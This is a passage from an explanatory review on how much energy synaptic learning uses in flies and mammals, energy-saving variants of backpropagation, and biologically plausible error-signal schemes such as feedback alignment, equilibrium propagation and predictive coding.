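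No plausible number of synapses could account for this gap. At 9 picojoules each, it would take 11 billion synapses to use 100 mJ in an hour, or almost 3 million for every neuron in the mushroom bodies. Making new protein doesn't account for it either. By Karbowski's figures, which are for rats, building all the protein in the receiving side of a synapse from scratch takes about 40 million ATP molecules, or a few picojoules. A fly's synapse would have to need millions of times as much energy as a rat's to account for the gap.

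This is hard to reconcile with Li and van Rossum's explanation that long-term memory uses so much energy because it requires new proteins. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* (Karbowski, 2021) even estimates that the late phase of plasticity, which makes changes last, uses much less energy than the early phase. In flies, however, the lasting form of memory is the one that uses a lot of energy. Both findings could be right if most of the energy for a lasting memory is spent outside the synapses that store it.

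The case against gradient descent depends heavily on which estimate of the energy per synaptic change is right. At 9 picojoules each, the 100 million synaptic updates needed to learn handwritten digits would use about 1 mJ. If instead 1,000 changed synapses account for the whole 100 mJ, each change uses 0.1 mJ, and the same training would use 10,000 joules, or about 45 years of a fly's normal energy use.

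Both figures are for forming a memory, and keeping it may take little additional energy. In Karbowski's 2019 model of a synapse, energy use jumps during learning and soon returns to its usual level, while the memory fades much more slowly. Longer memories generally take proportionally more energy in this model, but slowing the synapse's internal reactions makes memories last longer for the same energy.

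### Where the missing energy might go

Girard and colleagues say it is unclear whether most of the energy goes to synapses, to networks of neurons or to the rest of the body. Some of it may go to replay, in which the brain repeats patterns of activity from an earlier experience. Replay helps to stabilise memories in mammals and also occurs in flies. Training may also change a fly's behaviour or physiology in ways that use energy, and giving control flies the odours and shocks separately may not fully correct for this.

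Plaçais and colleagues tested two mutant strains that cannot form normal long-term memories, and both still ate more after spaced training. This is direct evidence that the extra feeding is a poor measure of the energy used for storage. The researchers say it is not yet known what the extra food is used for.

Some of the sugar appears to act as a signal. ESPCI Paris' *When learning makes the Brain Hungry* (2026) describes experiments in which spaced training reactivated sugar-sensing neurons that are normally quiet in a well-fed fly. When the fly then ate sugar, these neurons triggered the release of a hormone that helps to stabilise the memory. Flies that had no food then formed weaker long-term memories, possibly because they lacked the signal rather than the energy.

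Experiments on fly larvae support the same conclusion. *Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases in Drosophila larvae* (Eschment, Franz and colleagues, 2020) reports that larvae normally formed a memory that needed no new protein, but after an hour of eating sugar they formed one that did. Sugar suppressed the usual kind of memory, while an hour of eating yeast or a day on high-calorie food did not, so the larvae seem to respond to sugar in particular rather than to their total energy supply.

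Learning also changes how other cells use fuel. *Diverting glial glycolytic flux towards neurons* (2024) reports that when a fly learns to recognise danger, a stress hormone makes glia, the brain's support cells, use less pyruvate for their own growth and repair and leave more for neurons. An animal may therefore form a memory partly by putting off maintenance in other cells.

The objection about appetite does not apply to the survival experiments, because the flies had nothing to eat, but those experiments have the problem of thirst. Measuring energy use directly would avoid both problems, and Girard and colleagues recommend measuring the heat flies give off during learning. The effect should be easy to see if their estimate is right. A fly normally uses about 100 mJ in four hours, so spending another 100 mJ during the four hours of extra feeding would double its total energy use over that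 period.

They also propose varying the number of associations a fly learns. If learning two associations takes twice as much energy as learning one, synapses probably use most of it. If the second adds little, most of the energy goes to an overhead, such as opening the gate to long-term memory, and shouldn't be attributed to every synaptic change.

### Energy shortage and plasticity in mammals

Girard and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Potter and colleagues as evidence that an energy shortage in mammals blocks persistent synaptic changes but not transient ones. The study examined long-term potentiation, a strengthening of synapses that follows intense stimulation. The result resembles the starving fly's switch to a form of memory that uses less energy, but it does not show how much energy the persistent changes use. The study focused on AMPK, an enzyme that senses a cell's energy level,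 so the cell may block lasting changes as a precaution, well before it has too little energy to make them.

Measurements of whole brains suggest that any extra energy used during learning is modest. Karbowski notes that stimulating a mammal's brain raises its energy use by only about 10% above the resting level. That increase includes any extra energy used for learning during the stimulation, although replay and other later processes could use more.

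### Learning ability, lifespan and fertility

If learning takes a lot of energy, animals that are better at it should do worse in some other respect. They might use the energy each time they form a memory, or they might use it all the time to maintain a brain that can learn well, even when they have nothing to learn.

In *Learning Ability and Longevity*, Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) bred flies over many generations and found that those selected for better learning lived shorter lives. Flies selected for long life learned almost 40% less well when young, although this difference disappeared with age. Selection for learning had no effect on resistance to desiccation, which fell when Mery and Kawecki's flies formed a memory. The shorter lives of good learners are therefore probably a separate effect from the reduced resistance in the survival experiments.

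Eschment and colleagues list similar trade-offs in other animals. Researchers have linked learning to poorer foraging in bumblebees, slower juvenile development in mites and lower fertility in guppies and butterflies. Honeybees that are short of energy have worse memories. But in *What are the costs of learning?*, Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019) found only modest trade-offs in a parasitoid wasp, and concluded that they do not account for what the wasp gives up to learn quickly.

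These comparisons also do not show that energy use causes the trade-off. A gene that improves learning could shorten life for unrelated reasons. Weak memory may also evolve for reasons other than saving energy. Leadbeater and Watrobska (2025) argue in *What could evolve in the evolution of memory?* that evolution can favour animals that fail to store an experience or that easily overwrite it. A foraging bee, for example, may need to remember its last few flowers only until it decides whether to leave the patch. A lasting memory may be wasted on a fly larva, regardless of how much energy it uses, because metamorphosis rebuilds the brain structures that would hold it.

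## The energy cost of updating every synapse, and ways to reduce it

The energy an animal needs for learning depends on how much each synaptic change uses and how many changes the animal makes. Estimates of the energy per change differ by a factor of about ten million. The number of changes is easier to study, because a computer can record every change in an artificial network. Van Rossum and Pache did this for networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, and extrapolated the results to a network the size of a monkey's visual cortex.

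### Two measures of energy use

Nobody knows whether a small synaptic change uses less energy than a large one, so van Rossum and Pache use two measures. M0 is the number of updates, whatever their size. M1 is the total size of the updates, ignoring their signs. If a weight changes by +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1, then M0 is 3 and M1 is 0.6, although the weight ends up only 0.2 higher. Both measures come from one formula:

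M_α = Σ |Δw|^α

Here Δw is the change in one weight on one trial, and the sum covers all weights and all trials. Setting α to 1 gives M1. As α approaches 0, every change counts as 1 regardless of its size, which gives M0.

M0 would be the better measure if most of the energy goes into starting a change, for example setting the molecular tag that marks a synapse for lasting strengthening. M1 would be better if most of it goes into material, such as the receptors that a synapse adds or removes. *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* reports no experiment that tests which measure is better. Both measures treat strengthening and weakening a synapse as using the same energy, and neither includes any energy saved when synapses change together.

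### Counting updates in networks that learn digits

Van Rossum and Pache varied the number of units in the network's single hidden (middle) layer. They trained each network by backpropagation, one image at a time. After each 1,000 images they tested the network on images not used in training, and they stopped training when it got 95% right.

A network with 100 hidden units and about 79,000 synapses reaches the minimum of 100 million updates after about 1,260 images. One pass through the full training set of 60,000 images would take 4.8 billion updates.

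Larger networks needed somewhat fewer images but had many more synapses to change. M0 grew as the number of hidden units to the power 0.75, and M1 grew as that number to the power 0.43. A network with ten times as many hidden units therefore made about 5.6 times as many updates, and the total size of its changes was about 2.7 times as large. M1 grew more slowly because each update was smaller in a larger network.

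Van Rossum and Pache then extrapolated to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, which in macaques has about 300 billion synapses. If all of these synapses changed after every image, learning the digits would take about 100,000 times more updates than necessary, and the total size of the synaptic changes (M1) would be about 700 times larger than necessary.

The extrapolation goes far beyond the networks compared, which had 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units. V1 has about 3.8 million times as many synapses as the smallest. For M0 to grow only 100,000 times, learning must keep getting faster as the network grows, until V1 needs about 38 times fewer images to learn all ten digits, or about 33 instead of 1,260. If learning stopped getting faster at some size, the excess would be larger, up to about 4 million times, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the number.

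### What this might mean for a brain

As a rough estimate, if the 100 mJ a fly uses to form a lasting memory all goes to changing 1,000 synapses, each change uses 0.1 mJ. At that rate, learning the digits would use 10,000 joules, enough to run a 20-watt human brain for about 8 minutes. A network the size of V1 would use 100,000 times more, enough to run the brain for 1.6 years.

Other assumptions give very different estimates. Under M1, a small update uses less energy than a large one. Li and van Rossum found that backpropagation moves the weights along a path at least 20 times longer than the direct route to their final values. If the direct route uses 0.1 mJ for each of the 79,000 synapses, a path 20 times longer uses about 160 joules. The molecular estimate of 9 picojoules per synapse gives a much smaller total.

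| Assumed energy use | Network with 100 hidden units | Network the size of V1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mJ per update of any size (M0) | 10,000 J, or 8 minutes of brain power | 1 billion J, or 1.6 years |
| 0.1 mJ per weight for the direct route (M1) | 160 J, or 8 seconds | 110,000 J, or 1.5 hours |
| 9 picojoules per update of any size | 0.0009 J, or 45 microseconds | 90 J, or 4.5 seconds |

The figure of 1.6 years depends on four assumptions: the fly's energy goes into its synapses rather than a fixed overhead such as replay, about 1,000 synapses change, a tiny update uses as much energy as a large one, and a mammal's synapse uses as much as a fly's. The number 1,000 is only a guess, and if 100,000 synapses changed, every figure in the first two rows would be 100 times smaller. Girard and colleagues say only that the energy used to learn many associations "could rapidly become enormous" if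 synapses are the main consumers.

Still, updating every synapse is wasteful under either measure, and more wasteful in larger networks. Evolution could favour a less wasteful method even if it saved only a modest amount of energy. Van Rossum and his colleagues have proposed several such methods, but each slows learning, reduces accuracy or requires extra machinery.

### Changing fewer synapses

The simplest way to save energy is to let only some synapses change. Choosing a different random set for each image slowed learning and did not reduce the total energy, but keeping the same set throughout training reduced both M0 and M1.

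It matters which synapses can change, because a signal must pass through two synapses between an input and an output. If a random tenth of the synapses in each layer can change, only one path in a hundred has two synapses that can both change. To avoid this, Van Rossum and Pache chose a group of hidden units and let all the synapses into and out of those units change, while the rest stayed fixed. These subnetworks worked best with about 60 hidden units for M0 and about 100 for M1. With this method, the energy needed for learning no longer depended on the size of the whole network.

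If only a fixed set of synapses is updated, a larger network no longer learns faster. This restriction can also limit what the network learns. When van Rossum and Pache trained a small network for 30 passes through the data, holding some of its synapses constant lowered its final accuracy.

Another method selects which synapses to update anew for each image. The network calculates all the changes by backpropagation but makes only the largest ones. This is close to steepest descent when energy use depends on total absolute change. Van Rossum and Pache applied the method to the synapses between the inputs and the hidden units, and always updated those leading to the outputs. In one test, only about 1% of the input synapses changed for each image. Different synapses were selected at different times, so learning remained spread across the network, and the final accuracy of the small network barely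 dropped.

Making only the largest changes greatly reduced M0 but saved little M1. If two weights must rise by 3 and 1 units, the total is 4 whether they change together or one at a time. The method saves M1 only when it avoids changes that training would later reverse. It also needs more information than updating a fixed subnetwork, because selecting the largest changes requires a proposed change for every synapse. Van Rossum and Pache found that synapses could compete within each neuron instead of across the whole layer, which seems easier for a brain to do.

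Some evidence suggests that brains restrict plasticity. During motor learning, lasting changes seem to occur only on certain branches of a neuron, and experimenters cannot produce the persistent form of synaptic strengthening twice in quick succession. Pache and van Rossum (2023), in *Energetically efficient learning in neuronal networks*, predict that if synapses compete, blocking plasticity at one will cause another to change in its place. They report some signs of this competition, but the general rules are unknown.

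### Storing changes temporarily

Restricting plasticity does not stop a weight from going up on one trial and down on the next. Li and van Rossum studied this problem in the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that learns to sort patterns into two groups. They compared the energy it used with the energy needed to set each weight directly to its final value. For N synapses and P random patterns, the ratio is approximately

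√(πP) / (2 − P/N)

A neuron with 1,000 synapses can learn at most about 2,000 such patterns. The formula gives a ratio of 56 for 1,000 patterns and about 770 for 1,900, though Li and van Rossum put the ratio for 1,900 at about 900. The waste grows with the number of patterns because fewer settings of the weights sort them all correctly, so the weights change back and forth for longer before reaching one.

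Their solution is synaptic caching, which stores changes in a temporary form and makes them permanent only occasionally. It works as follows.

1. Each synapse has a transient part and a persistent part, and its strength is their sum.
2. After each example, a learning rule such as backpropagation calculates a change, and the synapse adds it to the transient part.
3. The transient part slowly decays towards zero.
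4. When the transient part passes a threshold in either direction, the synapse adds it to the persistent part and resets the transient part to zero. This is called consolidation.

Suppose the learning rule calls for changes of +3, −2, +2, −1, +2 and +1, and the threshold is 4. Without caching, the synapse makes six permanent changes with a total size of 11. With caching and no decay, the transient part goes through 3, 1, 3, 2 and 4 before it reaches 5 and passes the threshold. The synapse then makes one permanent change of 5, because the opposing changes cancelled out while they were still transient.

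The best threshold depends on how much energy it takes to hold a transient change. Li and van Rossum treat the transient part as a random walk, in which K updates of size η move it up or down. Ignoring decay, the energy per synapse is about

η²K/θ + θ(1 + cT)/3

where θ is the threshold, T is the number of trials, and c is the energy used per trial to hold one unit of transient change. The first term is the energy for consolidation during learning, which falls as the threshold rises. The second covers upkeep and a final consolidation at the end, and it grows with the threshold. With 1,200 updates of size 1 and cT equal to 3, the best threshold is 30 and the total is 80 units, compared with 1,200 units if every update is permanent.

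In the digit task, caching could in principle remove almost all the waste, so that learning used no more energy than the direct route. The actual saving depends on how quickly transient changes fade and how much energy they need. If they fade quickly, the synapse must consolidate them often or lose them. A high threshold can save more energy but slow learning, and van Rossum and Pache found that learning failed altogether if the threshold was too high.

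Caching resembles synaptic tagging and capture, a process in mammals. Strong stimulation of one synapse makes proteins available to others on the same neuron, so weak changes there become permanent instead of fading. Similarly, in Li and van Rossum's main version of caching, one synapse that passes the threshold triggers consolidation across the whole neuron. They predict that a large enough build-up of transient changes should trigger consolidation even without a reward or a surprise.

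Flies fit the model less well, although they provide its main evidence on energy. Their temporary and persistent memories use separate pathways, and researchers think that forming one excludes the other. A fly may therefore be unable to build up a temporary change and then make it permanent at the same synapse, as caching requires. In mammals, temporary and persistent strengthening seem to occur at the same synapses, but the difference in energy use is less certain.

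### Learning only from mistakes

Backpropagation usually changes the weights even when the network gives the right answer, because the loss is rarely exactly zero. For example, the correct digit may have the highest output, at 0.8, but still produce a loss because the target is 1. Pache and van Rossum (2026), in *Mistake gating leads to energy and memory efficient continual learning*, tested updating the weights only when the network makes a mistake.

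The simplest version soon learned the training images but did less well on new ones. It stopped adjusting as soon as it got an image right, so a slight change to the image could make its answer wrong again. Pache and van Rossum therefore had the network keep learning from any image it had ever got wrong. This needs one yes-or-no label per image, and it reduced the number of updates by 50 to 80% in most tests and by 88% on a set of 240,000 digits.

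The method also reduces the number of examples an animal would have to store for later replay. When Pache and van Rossum used more training images, the number the network needed to keep grew roughly as the square root of the total. They suggest that the hippocampus, a brain area that stores recent events, might keep mainly those that once produced an error. Items that people once got wrong but now get right do evoke a larger electrical response in the brain than items they always got right.

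Skipping examples does not help a learner that gets almost everything wrong. A network learning from scratch to classify photographs of animals and objects got nearly every image wrong at first, so it had to learn from nearly all of them and saved nothing. A network that already knew seven categories could learn three more with about half the usual updates on the new images, provided its early layers stayed fixed. The second network is probably a better model of an adult animal, which rarely learns a task without any relevant experience.

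The method assumes that the learner finds out when it is wrong and recognises examples it has seen before. Both are easy with a dataset of labelled digits. An animal in the wild may get feedback late or not at all, and it seldom sees exactly the same thing twice.

### Learning less when energy is short

An animal may sometimes do best not to form a lasting memory. In *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, simulated flies met a dangerous odour every day and could learn to avoid it. Persistent memory let them avoid it almost perfectly after about four days, but reduced their energy reserves. Temporary memory used no energy but faded between encounters, so they avoided the odour at most 70% of the time.

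In one test, flies that began with half their full reserves lived an average of 5.6 days with temporary memory. With persistent memory, they lived 4.4 days if its energy use followed M1 and 2.4 days if it followed M0. They died sooner under M0 because even tiny corrections to a well-learned memory used the full amount of energy.

Flies lived longest when they could switch between the two. The best rule used persistent memory when

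1.01 × reserve + 1.76 × surprise > 1

where the reserve runs from 0 to 1 and surprise is the difference between the expected and actual punishment. A fly with 80% of its reserves would form a persistent memory if the surprise exceeded about 0.11, while one with 50% would need a surprise of about 0.28. This agrees with the finding that starving flies stop forming persistent memories of shocks. The model does less well with food: real flies form a lasting memory of an odour paired with sugar only when hungry, whereas simulated flies gained most from one when their reserves were high.

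### Energy that the measures leave out

M0 and M1 do not include the energy of signalling between neurons, and a method that saves energy on plasticity may need more signalling. For example, a network that learned only from its mistakes usually had to process more images in total. Karbowski argues that plasticity uses less energy than signalling because plasticity mainly involves reactions between proteins, while signalling requires pumping ions across membranes. If plasticity uses 10% as much energy as signalling, a 5% increase in signalling would cancel the savings from halving plasticity's energy use.

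Learning can also reduce the energy an animal uses later. *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks* (Xue, Rezayat and colleagues, 2026) used fluorescent sensors to track glucose inside the neurons of mice. As the mice learned a maze, the hippocampus used less glucose on each run. When the researchers blocked the familiar route, glucose use rose again, although average neural activity did not change significantly. The extra glucose may therefore have gone into plasticity.

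The motor cortex likewise used less glucose per successful reach as mice learned to grasp a pellet. When the researchers followed each early training session with a drug that blocks protein production, glucose use stayed high. Lasting changes may thus offset some of the energy they require by making a skill more efficient. The sensors measured falls in glucose across many neurons, so they cannot show how many joules went into each synapse or how long the savings would take to offset that energy.

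### What the energy premise rules out

The premise that changing synapses takes a lot of energy is a good reason to doubt that a large brain permanently changes every synapse after every experience, but not to doubt that brains follow a gradient. Van Rossum and his colleagues trained networks on digits by backpropagation and still saved energy by limiting which changes the networks stored, when they stored them, and which examples they learned from.

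Some of these methods change the path that learning takes. When only a fixed subnetwork can change, learning follows the gradient for those weights alone, and learning only from mistakes in effect drops some examples from the loss. Caching can follow the original path almost exactly if transient changes do not fade. In every case, the gradient still determines whether a weight increases or decreases.

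The experiments do not show that animals use any of these methods. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and simple images, and the energy measures are guesses about biology. But a sceptic who uses the energy premise to argue against gradient descent in general would have to show that animals cannot make such savings. That would be difficult, because transient and restricted plasticity both exist in real brains.

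### Brains and the electricity used to train AI

Another energy argument rests on comparing the brain directly with AI systems. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) say in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that the human brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. This difference does not by itself show that brains learn by a better method than gradient descent.

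Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 language model, took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, so the training used about as much energy as 88,000 brains use in that time. But this ratio combines the effects of hardware, the amount of data and the learning algorithm.

Hardware affects how much energy each calculation uses. Epoch AI reports that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year. At that rate, the same calculations would need about half as much electricity after two years. Chips also handle inactive connections differently from brains. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, point out that conventional chips carry out every calculation regardless of a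 connection's strength, so a weight of zero saves no energy.

The amount of data also differs greatly. The largest AI systems train on trillions of data points, according to Our World in Data, and Epoch AI says that the data for a modern language model include a significant share of the text on the internet. A person who heard 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 19,000 years to hear a trillion words. Grok 4 also learned about far more subjects than any one person does, so Grok 4 and a person did not use their energy to learn the same things.

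The algorithm's own share is harder to isolate. In backpropagation, the backward pass calculates both an error for each unit and a change for each weight, so it takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A method that learned equally well from the same data without a backward pass would need about a third as many calculations, which would reduce the ratio from 88,000 brains to about 29,000. A method that needed much less data could reduce it far more, but we can't tell from the electricity figure alone whether the brain has one.

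AI training also usually changes the weights permanently only once per batch of examples, not after each one. Pache and van Rossum compare this to synaptic caching. The large electricity bill for training therefore does not come from the kind of updating that the energy premise rules out.

Measuring the algorithm's effect would require keeping the hardware, the data and the final accuracy the same. Pache and van Rossum's 2023 review reports a comparison of this kind, using training time instead of electricity. Both versions used backpropagation, but one skipped images that the network already classified correctly. This made training 1.2 times faster on the standard set of digits and 7.6 times faster on the larger set.

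## What a synapse can know, and circuits that could deliver error signals

The energy-saving methods that van Rossum and his colleagues tested still used backpropagation to work out how each weight should change. They therefore depend on a synapse being able to get its own slope, which contradicts the information premise. A network with one hidden layer shows which parts of the calculation a synapse could do alone and which need information from elsewhere.

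### Backpropagation with one hidden layer

Let x_j be the activity of input neuron j, W_ij the strength of its synapse onto hidden neuron i, and V_ki the strength of the synapse from hidden neuron i onto output neuron k. The forward pass is

a_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j

h_i = f(a_i)

y_k = Σ_i V_ki h_i

where f converts a neuron's total input into its activity. The error of output neuron k is its target minus its activity, e_k = t_k − y_k. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, backpropagation changes the weights by

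ΔV_ki = α e_k h_i

ΔW_ij = α f′(a_i) (Σ_k V_ki e_k) x_j

where f′(a_i) is how sharply the hidden neuron responds to a small change in its input.

The output synapses pose little difficulty, because each one sits on an output neuron and needs only that neuron's error and the activity arriving from the hidden neuron. A hidden synapse has local access to x_j and a_i, but not to the sum in brackets.

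Suppose a hidden neuron has synapses of strength 2 and 1 onto two output neurons. The first output is 0.5 too low and the second is 0.3 too high. Multiplying each error by the strength of the matching synapse and adding the results gives 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, so the synapses from the hidden neuron's active inputs should grow stronger. If the two strengths were 1 and 2 instead, the sum would be −0.1, and the same synapses should grow weaker. The information available at those synapses doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the outgoing strengths are properties of synapses on other neurons. This is the weight transport problem. A brain could solve it with a second set of connections running backwards, but the strength of each would have to keep matching that of its forward partner as both changed.

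The synapse also lacks the errors e_k, which arise in later neurons. Backpropagation needs a separate phase to send them back, while each neuron keeps its earlier activity for the final multiplication. Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025) object in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* that real neurons send and receive signals in both directions all the time. They add that gradient descent can turn a positive weight negative, but a biological synapse cannot switch from exciting its target to inhibiting it.

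The term f′(a_i) is also a problem, because a neuron either fires a spike or does not, and such a response has no useful slope. This may be the least serious problem, though. Ziyin and colleagues trained networks whose units could take only a few activity levels. Ordinary backpropagation could train only the last layer, but their two-signal rule performed close to the best possible with about four levels.

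Tasks that unfold over time make the storage problem worse. The standard method, backpropagation through time, treats each moment as another layer and works through the moments in reverse. For a two-second decision in steps of 10 milliseconds, each neuron would have to store 200 past activities. A synapse could instead keep an eligibility trace, a fading chemical record of its own recent activity, until a signal about the outcome arrives. O'Reilly describes traces of this kind that last several seconds in the hippocampus and the cortex. But a trace records only what happened at its own synapse, and the exact gradient also requires a record of how that activity affected other neurons in the meantime.

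### What makes a rule local

Zahid, Guo and Fountas (2023), in *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation*, take local plasticity to mean that a synapse's change depends on the activity of the two neurons it connects. Ziyin and colleagues also allow nearby concentrations of ions and of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that affect many synapses at once. Taken together, a local rule has the form

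Δw = F(w, pre, post, trace, m)

where w is the synapse's own strength, pre is the signal arriving from the sending neuron, post is the state of the receiving neuron near the synapse, trace is a record of earlier values of these, and m is the neuromodulator concentration.

The definition is strict about the sending neuron. A synapse gets that neuron's spikes, but not the voltage in its branches. It is lenient about the receiving neuron, since "post" can include any signal that some connection brings there. If a signal equal to

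δ_i = f′(a_i) Σ_k V_ki e_k

reaches hidden neuron i, the rule ΔW_ij = α δ_i x_j is local. Proposals for gradient learning in the brain are therefore mostly proposals for getting something close to δ_i into the neuron.

### Random feedback

The simplest proposal, feedback alignment, gives up on matching the forward weights and sends the errors back through fixed random connections B:

δ_i = f′(a_i) Σ_k B_ik e_k

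In the example above, backward strengths of 3 and 1 would give 1.2 instead of 0.7, which still has the right sign. Strengths of 1 and 3 would give −0.4, so the hidden synapses would change in the wrong direction.

Learning can correct this by changing the forward weights. Suppose an output neuron has a positive backward connection to a hidden neuron. Whenever the output is too low, the feedback strengthens the hidden neuron's active inputs, so the hidden neuron becomes more active in that situation. The output synapse changes by α e_k h_i, which is positive because the error and the hidden activity are both positive. Over many examples, the forward weight takes on the sign of the backward one, and the random feedback becomes a usable estimate of the gradient.

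*Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath, 2026) credits this discovery to a 2016 paper by Lillicrap and colleagues, in which random feedback did about as well as backpropagation on simple tasks. *LoCA* (2026) shows how much random feedback depends on the forward weights being free to adapt. In a language model with frozen weights, random feedback had an average cosine of −0.005 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A feedback map fitted to the model reached 0.3 to 0.5, but the fitting used gradients from a backward pass.

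Random feedback works much less well in deep networks. Boeshertz and colleagues trained networks of up to four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image, to classify small photographs. In the deepest network, alignment with the true gradient rose at first and then stopped rising. They measured the effective rank of 100 successive updates, here roughly the number of independent directions the updates took. It came close to 100 with backpropagation but ended at 12 with random feedback. The random-feedback updates varied too little in direction for alignment to keep rising.

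An optimiser called Muon, which evens out the size of each update across its directions, raised the four-layer network's accuracy from 58.3% to 69.8%. Adding random noise to the updates did not help, so the extra directions must come from the error signal. Muon is not a realistic model of a synapse, because it needs information about a whole matrix of weights. Normalising the activity in each layer had a similar benefit, and brains have forms of normalisation.

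Random feedback needs no settling time. The amount of wiring it needs depends on the version. Direct feedback alignment, which connects every output to every hidden neuron, would need a billion backward connections for 1,000 outputs and a million hidden neurons. Random feedback also does not explain how errors travel back without mixing with ordinary activity.

Feedback works better when it is less random. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reports that backward weights with the correct signs, but not the correct sizes, come close to backpropagation's performance on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. If the connections between two brain areas are excitatory in both directions, their signs match automatically. But matching signs were not enough for Galloni and colleagues. Their forward and backward weights began 45° apart, and the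 angle between them grew during training when the researchers held the backward weights constant.

Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, attach a small side network to each hidden layer. The side network learns to predict the correct answer from that layer's activity, and the method uses the prediction's sensitivity to each neuron to convert the output error into an error for that neuron. Unlike feedback through fixed random connections, this feedback changes with the image. The method needs extra neurons for every layer, and each side network has two layers of its own that learn by gradient descent, so the credit assignment problem becomes smaller but remains.

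### Differences between a prediction and an outcome

Errors do not need their own connections if they take the form of changes in ordinary activity. In contrastive learning, a network with connections in both directions first settles on its own answer. It then receives the correct one, and the change spreads back through the same network. Each synapse changes by

Δw_ij ∝ (a_i a_j after the outcome) − (a_i a_j before it)

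where a_i and a_j are now the activities of the two neurons it connects. If the sending neuron stays at 2 while the receiving neuron rises from 3 to 3.7, the synapse changes in proportion to 7.4 − 6 = 1.4. This is the receiving neuron's error of 0.7 multiplied by the sending neuron's activity.

Equilibrium propagation is a version with a mathematical link to the gradient. It applies to networks that settle towards the minimum of some function E of their activity, called the energy, although it has nothing to do with metabolism. As Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, explain, the network settles once by itself and once while a small term, β times the loss, pulls its output towards the target. The slope for a weight is then approximately

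(1/β) × (∂E/∂w in the nudged state − ∂E/∂w in the free state)

and the approximation becomes exact as β shrinks to zero.

We can test the formula on the report's one-weight network, with an input of 2, a weight of 1 and a target of 6. Let the energy be ½(output − weight × input)². Without a nudge, the output settles at 2. With a nudge of β = 0.01, it settles at about 2.078, and the formula gives a slope of −15.7, close to the true −16. A stronger nudge of β = 0.1 gives −13.3. We can get a closer estimate, −16.7, by nudging the output both towards the target and away from it at that strength and using the difference, but the network must then compare two nudged states.

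This approach needs no separate error neurons, but the network needs time to settle, and the synapse must keep a record of one state to compare with the other. An energy function is also usually guaranteed to exist only if the weights are symmetric, so that the connection from A to B is as strong as the one from B to A. This requirement is another form of the weight transport problem. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, point out that a network containing both excitatory and inhibitory neurons cannot be symmetric. If A excites B and B inhibits A, the two weights have opposite signs, and an energy function may not exist.

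O'Reilly's temporal derivative model fits the same idea to the anatomy of the cortex and the thalamus, a deep brain structure that exchanges signals with the cortex. One learning cycle takes about 200 ms.

1. Many fairly weak connections from higher cortical areas drive neurons in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. Their activity represents a prediction.
2. Neurons in a lower cortical area fire a burst, which reaches the pulvinar through a few very strong connections and imposes the actual outcome.
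3. The pulvinar neurons send both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other. They do not calculate the difference.
4. Two-way connections spread the change through the cortex, so that each neuron becomes more or less active according to its part in the error.
5. Each synapse changes according to the rise or fall in activity.

O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes carry out the last step. Both respond to the same calcium signal, but CaMKII strengthens the synapse and DAPK1 weakens it. If CaMKII responds faster, it will mainly reflect the outcome, while DAPK1 still partly reflects the prediction. Suppose the calcium signal rises from 2 to 3. CaMKII may have reached 3 when DAPK1 is at 2.5, and the synapse strengthens in proportion to the difference of 0.5. The synapse doesn't change if the signal is steady, however strong it is.

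In this model, what happens next serves as the target, so the animal needs no teacher. Because the phases are also part of ordinary perception, learning requires little extra signalling. This matters if signalling uses most of the brain's energy.

The link to the gradient is looser than in equilibrium propagation. O'Reilly's original 1996 algorithm "clamped" the output to the target instead of nudging it by adding a term for the loss. Kerjan and colleagues say that updates from clamping do not generally follow the gradient of any loss, even when the clamp is very weak. In their tests, clamping did about as well as nudging when classifying photographs into 100 categories, but clearly worse on a shrunken version of ImageNet. Part of the difference came from the choice of loss, because nudging with squared error also did worse than nudging with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

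### Predictive coding

Predictive coding assigns an error to every layer. Each layer receives a prediction from its neighbour, and the error is the difference between the layer's actual activity and that prediction. In the form that Kerjan and colleagues use, the energy is half the sum of the squared errors:

E = ½ Σ_k ‖h_k − f_k(h_{k−1})‖²

where h_k is the activity of layer k and f_k is the prediction from the layer before it. Activity adjusts first to reduce the errors, and the weights change afterwards.

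In a chain with an input of 1, a first weight of 1 and a second weight of 2, the hidden activity is 1 and the output is 2. When the output is then fixed at a target of 3, the hidden activity would have to stay at 1 to match its input but rise to 1.5 to predict the output. With a step size of 0.1, it moves through 1.2, 1.3 and 1.35 towards 1.4, where the two influences balance. At 1.4, the hidden error is 0.4 and the output error is 0.2. Each weight changes by the error of the receiving neuron times the activity of the sending one, which gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the first weight and 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28 for the second.

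Backpropagation would change the two weights in the ratio 2 to 1, whereas predictive coding changes them here in the ratio 1.4 to 1. If the output is pulled only to 2.01, the ratio is 1.99 to 1. Predictive coding's weight changes thus approach the gradient when the outcome disturbs the network only slightly.

The final weight change is local, but while the network settles, the hidden neuron must receive the output error multiplied by 2, the strength of the forward connection. Standard predictive coding therefore needs matching forward and backward weights, as backpropagation does. It also needs neurons, or parts of neurons, that represent errors separately from activity.

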